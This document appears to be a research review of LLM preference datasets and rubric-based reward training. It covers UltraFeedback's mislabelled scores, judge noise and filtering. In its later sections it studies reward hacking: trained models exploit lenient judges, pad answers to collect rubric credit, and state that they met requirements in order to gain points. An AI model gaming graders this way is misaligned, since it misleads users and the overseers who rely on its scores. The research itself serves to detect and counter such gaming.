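In 2023 Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted UltraFeedback's chosen responses by overall score and read the ones at the top. Many were useless, and had an overall score of 10 despite damning critiques from GPT-4. In one case, the user wanted a customer-service chatbot for a bank, and GPT-4's critique was that the response "provided no output".

*Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), by an Argilla developer, reported that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high scores. To find the other affected responses, the team ran the critiques through a sentiment classifier and looked for hostile critiques attached to a score of 10. They found about 1,800 cases, and Argilla's announcement of its findings puts the number of suspect examples at about 2,000.

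The count is rough because the classifier was unreliable. It rated the critique of the empty bank response as 99% likely to be positive, perhaps because the critique was polite. The pattern was still clear. Across nearly all the instructions, the best response's score had a correlation of 0.35 with the classifier's rating of its critique. Among the roughly 10,000 highest-scoring responses, the correlation was −0.60, so higher scores tended to go with harsher critiques.

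This looks like a processing error, not a fault in the rubric's wording. GPT-4's critiques identified these responses as failures and explained why, so a better definition of "helpful" would not have changed the number in the dataset. When a rubric is faulty, the critique and the score usually agree, and both miss the problem. In that case, GPT-4 might have praised Response C for its thoroughness, given it a 9 and never mentioned the dose.

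Comparing a judge's reasons with its scores is therefore a useful check, but a mismatch can still be the rubric's fault. In Han and Kim's experiment, a judge described a conversation correctly and then gave the wrong verdict because the criterion contained a double negative. However, confusing wording is very unlikely to explain why about 2,000 of the worst scores became the best ones.

Argilla's bug report does not identify the step that went wrong. Such errors can arise in the code that extracts the score. In distilabel, Argilla's toolkit for producing this kind of data, one piece of code takes the number at the start of the judge's reply as the score. If the judge writes "4/5" when the other scores are out of 10, the code records a 4. A program that took the last number in "1/10" would record the worst score as the best. It is not known whether anything like this happened in UltraFeedback.

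### Rebuilding the labels

Argilla rebuilt the labels from the average of the four aspect ratings, ignoring the overall score. It then used DPO to train a model called Notus, following the recipe for Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B-beta. The two models differed only in their preference data, with Zephyr's labels coming from the overall scores.

The chosen response changed for about half of the instructions. The scoring error can't account for this, because the 2,000 suspect examples are only about 3% of the dataset. Most of the changes must come from ties, or from GPT-4 scoring different responses highest under its two grading procedures. If each procedure picked one of the four responses at random, they would differ 75% of the time. The 50% difference is therefore two thirds of the way from perfect agreement to chance. The choice between two reasonable ways of reading UltraFeedback's scores affects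 far more training labels than the error does.

Cui and colleagues found some evidence that aspect ratings work better than overall scores. They trained reward models, which predict how good a response is, on each set of scores together with the same human preference data. The version trained with aspect ratings predicted human preferences correctly 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for overall scores. Most of the gap came from WebGPT, one of the four test sets, where accuracy was 65.2% with aspect ratings and 62.0% with overall scores. WebGPT was also the only test set whose source had contributed no training data.

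They suggest this may be because grading aspects separately is more precise, or because seeing four responses together helps GPT-4 keep to one standard. Another possible reason, given Argilla's discovery, is that the overall scores in this comparison still included some failures recorded as 10s.

The error is well documented, but there is little evidence that removing it improved a model. Notus won 91.42% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions, and Zephyr won 90.60%. That is a difference of about seven instructions, which could easily be due to chance. On MT-Bench, Zephyr was slightly ahead, by 7.34 to 7.30. The new labels also changed the grading procedure as well as removing the faulty scores, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Argilla said it still had to find out whether corrected overall scores would work better or worse than the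 aspect ratings.

### What a safety scorer makes of the same pairs

*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examines whether UltraFeedback's labels reflect general quality or a particular set of priorities. It re-scores 500 random pairs with two reward models and counts how often the chosen response gets the higher score. One model, ArmoRM-8B, can return a general score or a score for a single attribute, such as safety.

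| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general score | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score | 45.2% |

Skywork's figure is good evidence that the labels contain real information, because its developers trained it without UltraFeedback. ArmoRM's two scores were computed on the same pairs, so the gap between them must come from what each score measures. Ranking responses by the safety score would produce a very different dataset.

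This doesn't show that the chosen responses are dangerous. The 45.2% agreement is only just distinguishable from chance (p = 0.033), and with 500 pairs the true figure could be from about 41% to just under 50%. UltraFeedback's instructions come mostly from general chat, trivia and language tasks, in which both responses are usually harmless and differ little in safety. If the safety score were random on 90% of the pairs and the labels favoured the less safe response in the other 10%, agreement would be about 45%. A slight tendency across all the pairs, such as lower safety scores for more forthcoming answers, could produce the same figure.

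The paper describes its results as consistent with labels that encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A simpler description is that the rubric had no criterion for harm, so safety could affect GPT-4's labels only where it overlapped with one of the four aspects. A more direct test would be to have people pick out the pairs in which one response is clearly safer, then check the labels on those pairs alone.

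### Do detailed rubrics make better training data?

UltraFeedback's two grading procedures differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't establish whether a more detailed rubric produces better labels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *AIR*. They kept the instructions and the number of training pairs the same and changed only the prompt a judge used to score responses from 0 to 9. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of labels using DPO.

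The simplest of the six prompts showed the judge one response and asked for a score, with no guidance. The other five showed two responses. Of these, one gave no guidance, one added score anchors, one required a short list of pros and cons, and one combined anchors with pros and cons. The fifth, and most detailed, had the judge answer a checklist of questions specific to the request before scoring.

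These are the trained models' average scores on five benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 34.03.

| Annotation prompt | ShareGPT instructions, Llama judge | ShareGPT instructions, Qwen judge | UltraFeedback instructions, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no guidance | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Two responses, no guidance | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Two, with anchors | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
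| Two, with pros and cons | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Two, with anchors and pros and cons | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Two, with a checklist | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

(Three of the paper's averages don't match its own benchmark scores. The table has 41.04 where the paper prints 40.04, 41.34 where it prints 41.70, and 41.35 where it prints 41.19.)

The simplest prompt ranked first every time and the checklist ranked last. He and colleagues conclude that developers should keep annotation prompts simple and rely on the judge's overall impression. But the simplest prompt was also the only one that showed a single response. Among prompts with no guidance, adding a second response lowered the average by 1.3 to 2.2 points, which accounts for most of the simplest prompt's lead over the checklist. Nobody tested a checklist on one response at a time, as HealthBench uses them.

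Anchors and explanations made no consistent difference. The anchors may have been too vague to matter, since they added little information to the numbers. A score of 8 or 9 meant an "exceptional response that excels in all aspects", and the other levels were similarly vague.

The checklist lowered the average by about 0.9 points relative to the other two-response prompts. The effect is small, and the paper gives one result for each prompt without showing how much results would vary if training were repeated. But the effect appeared with both judges and both sets of instructions. The models trained on checklist labels also did worst in all three comparisons on WildBench, one of the five benchmarks. WildBench grades with its own checklists, so the effect can't be due to benchmarks that ignore them.

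The quality of the checklists is a more likely explanation. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote four to seven questions for each request. In the published example, a user wants the main ideas of a marketing method summarised for an agency. The five questions include whether the response summarises the main ideas and whether it conveys the key takeaways, which are nearly the same thing. They also include whether the summary is concise and whether it covers all the essential points. The judge then had to base its score largely on how many questions it answered "yes", so every question counted about equally.

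A checklist like this has several of the defects that experts found in other machine-written rubrics. Such defects can matter a lot. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, judges picked the preferred response far more often with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they had written themselves. The *AIR* results are therefore a good reason to avoid hastily generated checklists, but they provide little evidence about careful ones.

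### Ties and unstable scores

Scoring one response at a time has a drawback, which is that two decent responses often get the same score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, gave 12 judges 5,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and compared their scores with GPT-4's preferences. Here are two of the judges, each on a five-point and a ten-point scale:

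| Judge | Scale | Chosen response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The ten-point scale reduced ties for both judges, but only Llama's additional untied pairs mostly matched GPT-4's preferences. For Llama, the share of pairs scored in the order GPT-4 preferred rose by 11.1 percentage points and the share in the opposite order by 4.3. For InternLM, the shares rose by 17.4 and 17.8 points, so the additional untied pairs matched GPT-4's order only about half the time. A developer who built a dataset with InternLM would get about twice as many labelled pairs with the ten-point scale as with the five-point scale, but the labels would be little better than random with either.

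Sometimes a tie is the correct label. When two responses are equally good, choosing either one is arbitrary, and in a dataset without ties these arbitrary choices look the same as real preferences.

The scores also varied when a judge rated the same response more than once. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge rate every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave a response its most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

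Suppose a judge gives a response the score it deserves 80% of the time, one point too many 10% of the time and one point too few 10% of the time. Two responses that both deserve a 4 will get different scores in 34% of cases, and each of those cases becomes a preference pair with a random label. If one response deserves a 4 and the other a 3, the judge will rank them correctly 83% of the time, tie them 16% of the time and reverse them only 1% of the time. Random variation of this size mostly creates false differences between equally good responses and rarely reverses a real difference.

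Girrbach and colleagues recommend using the judge's probabilities instead of the single number it writes. If $p(k)$ is the probability the judge assigns to writing the score $k$, the weighted score is

$$s = \sum_k k \, p(k)$$

A judge that is 70% likely to write 4 and 30% likely to write 5 gives a weighted score of 4.3. If the remaining 30% is on 3 instead, the weighted score is 3.7, although 4 is the most probable number in both cases. Weighting the scores by probability avoids most ties and gives the same result on every run. Compared with the ten-point scale, it raised average accuracy on pairs with a known preference by up to five percentage points, but it didn't help with some judges because their probabilities were too poorly calibrated.

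He and colleagues found the opposite when they used the scores for training. Models trained on labels from a single score at a temperature of 0 averaged 1.4 points higher than models trained on labels from weighted scores, and 1.9 points higher than models trained on labels from the average of five random runs. They suggest that a single run avoids noise. Another possible reason is that fractional scores almost never tie. Two similar responses often get the same whole-number score and are dropped from the data, but with weighted scores, a response that scores 4.02 is labelled as better than one that scores 4.01. If so, weighted scores might still be better for a developer who also requires a minimum gap between the two responses.

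### How large a gap to require

With the imaginary judge above, requiring a gap of at least two points would reduce the share of equally good pairs that get a label by chance from 34% to 2%. But the rule would also discard 83% of the pairs with a real difference of one point. A developer who cares about a fault that lowers the score by only one point, such as a missing warning, would lose most of the examples that could train a model to avoid it.

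In He and colleagues' experiments, models did best when trained on pairs with a medium score gap, 2 or 3 points on the scale from 0 to 9. They averaged 1.29 points higher than models trained on gaps of 1, and 5.42 points higher than those trained on gaps of 4 or more. Labels for pairs with large gaps are the most likely to be right, but He and colleagues think such pairs are too easy for the model. When one response is excellent and the other is broken, the model learns to avoid broken responses, which it may rarely write anyway.

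The quality of the chosen response matters as well as the gap between its score and the rejected one's. Trained models averaged 9.35 points higher when the chosen response scored 8 or 9 than when it scored 6 or less, though the distribution of gaps was similar in both groups. DPO compares the two responses only with each other, so it treats a 3 preferred over a 1 the same way as a 9 preferred over a 7.

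These rules may help less when combined. When He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, the rule about gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, from 42.15 to 42.60. Requiring high scores then added 1.36 points.

Requiring a minimum score gap between chosen and rejected responses protects against random variation but not against large, systematic errors. UltraFeedback's misrecorded scores would pass such a rule, because a failed response recorded as a 10 scores three points above a competent response rated 7. A rule that also favoured high-scoring chosen responses would select even more of these misrecorded responses.

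### Filtering labels with another model

Developers can also score the finished pairs with another model and delete those where it disagrees with the label. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied a reward model called FsfairX to five public preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a set of programming examples, where flaws such as syntax errors are easier to spot.

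The labels and the reward model can disagree on 20% to 30% of the pairs even when fewer of the labels are wrong. Suppose each is right 85% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the pairs. Deleting the pairs on which they disagree would remove about a quarter of the data and raise the share of correct labels from 85% to 97%.

The improvement depends on the reward model and GPT-4 making independent mistakes. In the comparison of decision models with language-model judges, very different kinds of graders often made the same confident errors. If the reward model and GPT-4 both favour long, confident answers, the filter will keep pairs in which an answer was preferred for its length.

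Filtering also imposes the second model's priorities on the dataset. On the 500 re-scored UltraFeedback pairs, a filter based on Skywork would delete 27%, and one based on ArmoRM's safety score would delete 55%. Either filter would leave a dataset with no apparent contradictions. If a label favours a cautious response for good reason, a reward model that mostly rewards helpfulness may well flag that label as a mistake.

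Djuhera and colleagues used their filter to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five sources. Their first version kept pairs only if the reward model agreed with the label, the prompt was well written and the chosen response had a fairly high reward. These are the average scores on 14 benchmarks for two models trained on it, compared with TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
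|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version (170,000 pairs) | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, final version (190,000 pairs) | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The first version did slightly better overall with 37% fewer pairs, but both models became a little worse at following precise instructions. The filter had removed too many reasoning problems and requests for information. For the final version, Djuhera and colleagues put back 20,000 pairs. Most were mathematics and programming examples in which the reward model still agreed with the label, and 3,000 were information and reasoning examples with less well-written prompts. Restoring these pairs helped more than the original filtering had.

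They conclude that no single filter is enough. Their results support that but don't show how much deleting doubtful labels contributed, because UltraMix also differs from TuluDPO in its sources, size and mix of tasks.

Checking a rubric on a benchmark before labelling begins can also miss defects. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that edits to a rubric can pass such checks but still shift the judge's labels on other kinds of request, and that this shift can carry over to models trained on those labels.

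## Training models on rubric scores

A preference dataset is complete before training starts, so its errors stay the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the judge keeps scoring new responses as the model changes, so the model can also learn bad habits that the rubric's author never anticipated.

Most work on this kind of training builds on *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which Gunjal and colleagues used the weighted checklist score as the reward. A rubric with penalties needs a small change to the formula. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

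$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j + \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

A response earns points for each requirement it meets and each fault it avoids, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion and gave each label a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The rubric below uses those weights for the ibuprofen question. Response B is the two-sentence reply from earlier. Response D says that ibuprofen is fine and adds general advice about headaches.

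| Criterion | Weight | Response B | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | met | unmet |
| Avoids recommending more than 1,200 mg in 24 hours | 0.9 | met | met |
| Says when to see a doctor about a headache | 0.7 | unmet | met |
| Suggests rest | 0.3 | unmet | met |
| Suggests drinking water | 0.3 | unmet | met |
| Lists common causes of headaches | 0.3 | unmet | met |
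| **Score** | **3.5** | **1.9/3.5 = 0.54** | **2.5/3.5 = 0.71** |

Response D scores higher than Response B even though it omits the one fact the user needed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation between criteria. If GRPO compared only these two responses, it would give Response D a signal of +1 and Response B a signal of −1.

A higher weight on the warning helps only if it exceeds 1.6, the combined weight of the criteria that Response D meets and Response B doesn't. Long rubrics make that threshold harder to exceed. The medical rubrics in that study have about 30 criteria per question, so a model can earn many easy points before it needs a difficult one.

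Rubric rewards can still beat a vaguer reward. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on 3,500 health prompts. It scored 23.9% on HealthBench when its rewards came from a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and 35.9% when the judge saw a rubric and gave one overall rating. In their main experiments, GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the measured gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. This can't explain their smaller gains on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

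### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much the training judge's mistakes matter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. They did this once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics.

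The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which gave training rewards. GPT-4o mini, the weak judge, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. When the weak judge erred, it was usually too lenient. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected, and 4.4% rejected one that the panel credited.

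To track the effect on training, the researchers tested the model every 25 updates on 300 prompts per subject. They looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one test but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

Here $N_j$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_j$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

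| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge on medical prompts, the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate could rise even if the model found no new way to exploit the judge. A model gets credit early for the criteria it can really meet, so later credits come increasingly from those it can't. Other results do show a modest decline in quality. With the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then slipped to 0.360. HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by update 200 and fell to 0.277 by update 450, a loss of 19% of the gain (the paper says 25%). With the strong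 judge, the model finished at 0.316.

The panel can be wrong too. Against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on a version of F1 that averages the scores for "met" and "unmet" verdicts, while the panel's members scored 79.7 to 80.9. So there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3, but on responses from models that had not trained against it. Each training run happened only once.

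Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The panel's score rose as this gap narrowed and fell as it widened, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in magnitude. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it didn't show when to stop.

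In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 on medical prompts when it could see the rubric, while the model trained with the weak judge never exceeded 0.38 without seeing the rubric. Much of what these models have to learn may be what a typical rubric requires, rather than how to meet those requirements.

### Three recurring mistakes

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each, and a smaller model sorted them into three groups:

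- In 36.0%, the judge gave full credit for part of a compound criterion. For example, a response says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but the criterion also requires it to mention interference with tablets.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied as if the response had stated it. "Take care with ibuprofen" might get credit for a warning about blood pressure.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted the right topic or a related idea in place of the specific claim. A response might mention blood pressure but say that ibuprofen lowers it.

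The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

The rubric is partly responsible for the first mistake. When a criterion is non-atomic, the judge has to give all the points or none to a response that meets only part of it. The grading prompt told judges to require every part, except in lists introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item was enough. A judge could reasonably apply either rule to "Mentions risks, including raised blood pressure and interference with tablets". Splitting the criterion would remove the ambiguity, but it would also create more small, separate points, which can make compensation easier. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

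*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) provides evidence of the second mistake. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training, deleting whatever a chosen criterion required. GPT-4o mini still credited 82.0% of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deletion may have changed nothing in some responses because they never contained the required content. Even so, most credits did not depend on that content.

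A response can also earn credit by describing itself as correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) warmed up a model by training it on a teacher's rubric-satisfying responses, then trained it on rubric rewards for science questions. After 600 updates, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for wording such as claims to have met the requirements. When the same judge regraded those responses with an added instruction not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a second model, which was warmed up with the teacher guiding its own responses, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Part of the first model's high score therefore came from grading instructions that did not rule out credit for such claims alone.

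### When a strong judge still rewards worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge with the original model's on 500 prompts, to separate the rubric's effect from the judge's. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it assessed the answers without them. Errors by the training judge can't explain this reversal, because the same panel did both assessments.

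The judges without the rubrics gave these average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% on criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-checking criteria they met fell slightly. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses that met more of the content-rewarding criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not change. The responses seem to have gained errors mainly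 by making more claims.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and 22.5% of the weight goes to errors and unwanted content. When both methods produced a clear winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82% of RubricHub prompts.

### Are holistic judges a fair standard?

The judges without the rubrics still had criteria, because their prompt listed the first five qualities in the table and described several levels of each. Padding lowered the scores for both concision and relevance. The score for factual correctness depended on the number of mistakes, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower score. The prompt also included an instruction to prefer a short, accurate response to a long list with several errors. The experiment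 therefore compared a rubric that mostly rewarded content with one that strongly penalised excess.

The result is still meaningful, because four false statements in a medical answer are worse than two, however long the answer is. But a reader who wanted a thorough reference might accept some of the wordiness that these judges penalised.

Strong judges also disagree about this trade-off. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with different models, using a prompt that covered usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and unnecessary length. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model to one trained on a weighted sum. In science, the untrained model won 1.2% of decided pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and 90.3% with GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek's preference seems to reflect more weight on the trained model's extra completeness than on its length. In writing, both judges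 almost always preferred the trained model.

A judge's overall verdict can show that a rubric leaves something out, but the size of the loss depends on the judge's priorities. Blind comparisons by the people who will use the answers would be a better standard, but neither study ran them.

### Changing how criteria are combined

Researchers have proposed changing the aggregation rule, the criteria that count at each step, or the rubric itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which changes the aggregation rule. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that match stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what the patient should do. The model rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, for example that delaying urgent care fails the whole group. A group earns its points only if the response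 meets every requirement in it.

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric has the blood-pressure warning and the dose limit in one group and the other four criteria in another. Response B, the better answer, then scores 0.54, and Response D drops to 1.6/3.5 = 0.46. If the advice about seeing a doctor moves to the first group, neither response passes that group, and Response D again scores higher, by 0.26 to 0. The result depends heavily on the grouping, and points from one group can still make up for failure in another.

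Grouping also rewards a model more for completing a nearly complete group than for meeting isolated criteria. Suppose a group earns credit only when all three of its equally weighted criteria are met, and a model meets two of them independently, each with probability $p$. Improving on the third then raises the expected reward $3p^2$ times as much as it would under a plain sum, which is 0.12 times as much if $p$ is 0.2 and 2.43 times as much if $p$ is 0.9.

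The study trained Qwen3-4B three times with each of several rewards and measured two HealthBench scores. Coverage uses criteria specific to each conversation, like those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses for both scores.

| Reward for medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
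|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
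| ProRubric, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so aggregation matters. Shorter answers and new weights barely helped. But asking the judge for one overall rating, as Gunjal and colleagues had done, worked as well as ProRubric. According to the study, its results don't show that requiring every criterion in a group is the best rule.

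The added criterion assessed whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the user. Adding it recovered nearly as much as regrouping did, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria are a major cause. This test somewhat favours the added criterion, because that criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Using both remedies worked better than using either alone.

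No reward in the table restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Ordinary supervised training on RubricHub's example answers reached 66.3, with about the same HealthBench coverage as ProRubric, but it hurt performance on some other tests. The size of the loss also depends on the judge. When the judge was Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, the fall in appropriateness from the weighted sum was 8 points rather than 28.

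The study could detect the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and rescoring them. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "is well organised" then earns points only when that criterion is kept.

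They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on other benchmarks. These are the 8-billion-parameter model's scores from Claude. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
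| 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline more than it improves the best model. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given higher scores than continuing with dropout. Stopping there requires a way to recognise that point, such as occasional checks by a stronger judge or Mahmoud and colleagues' probability test.

On medical prompts, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria matched or beat using the full rubric, while dropping 60% was slightly worse. A rival method, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses in a group, scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the full rubric's 28.2. The advantage of dropout persisted in runs of two passes through the data. However, each setting had only one run, and 50% dropout made no difference on medical prompts with the smallest model.

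Redundant criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same quality and each is dropped independently half the time, both are absent only 25% of the time. Dropping them together raises this to 50%, and doing so gave better results in both subjects at every model size. However, no form of dropout can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, provide a separate test of dropout. In their chat training, total rubric scores rose while scores on criteria about concision fell. Their own remedy, FRDA, sorts criteria into broad qualities such as factual reliability and communication style. It compares responses on each quality separately and gives the qualities equal weight. These are their late-training scores for Qwen3-4B:

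| Training | Arena-Hard v2.0 | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 67.41 | 79.56 | 40.71 | 53.76 |
| 30% dropped | 68.68 | 81.76 | 43.94 | 55.54 |
| 50% dropped | 69.54 | 81.41 | 44.95 | 55.33 |
| FRDA | 72.46 | 83.16 | 49.70 | 55.68 |

Dropout helped on all four benchmarks, though by less than FRDA on the first three. The large gain on GPQA-Diamond deserves some caution because the test has only 198 questions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between two training methods on that test ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across three repetitions. FRDA's equal weights are also a choice of priorities, because they protect a quality that few criteria cover whether or not it deserves that much influence.

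### Revising the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric alternates between training the model and revising the rubric. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. After each stage, the system gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails and clarifies vague wording. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision must improve agreement with a reference panel on separate responses and keep the original requirement.

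With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 78.4% on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, compared with 72.4% for ordinary GRPO. On HealthBench-Hard, it scored 13.02, compared with 10.56 for GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the training algorithm and not the rubric, scored 76.6% on PubMedQA and 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard, where it beat MetaRubric. With Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric led the best alternative on PubMedQA by 0.2 percentage points. Each setting had only one run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

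Fan and Yoon also trained a new model on the final revised rubric, which they kept fixed. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the 10.56 from ordinary training. They suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each one is suited to the errors the model is making at that stage. Another possibility is that a changing reward is harder to exploit, much as dropout makes overfitting harder. Either way, the result gives no reason to think the final rubric is better for training than the original.

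### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training begins. It uses one language model in several roles. The attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious flaw, the quality judge confirms the flaw, and the repairer revises the rubric so that the response no longer gets full marks. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error the original rubric did not check for. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

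This method searches directly for hackable rubrics, which models found hard to identify by reading. Across nine sets of response pairs, judging with the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 70.11% for the unrepaired rubrics and 73.97% for the best rival method. Two controls show that deliberately writing flawed responses contributed to the gain. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible flaws, and 72.80% when it wrote responses without trying to include flaws. The number of criteria hardly changed, so longer rubrics don't explain the gain.

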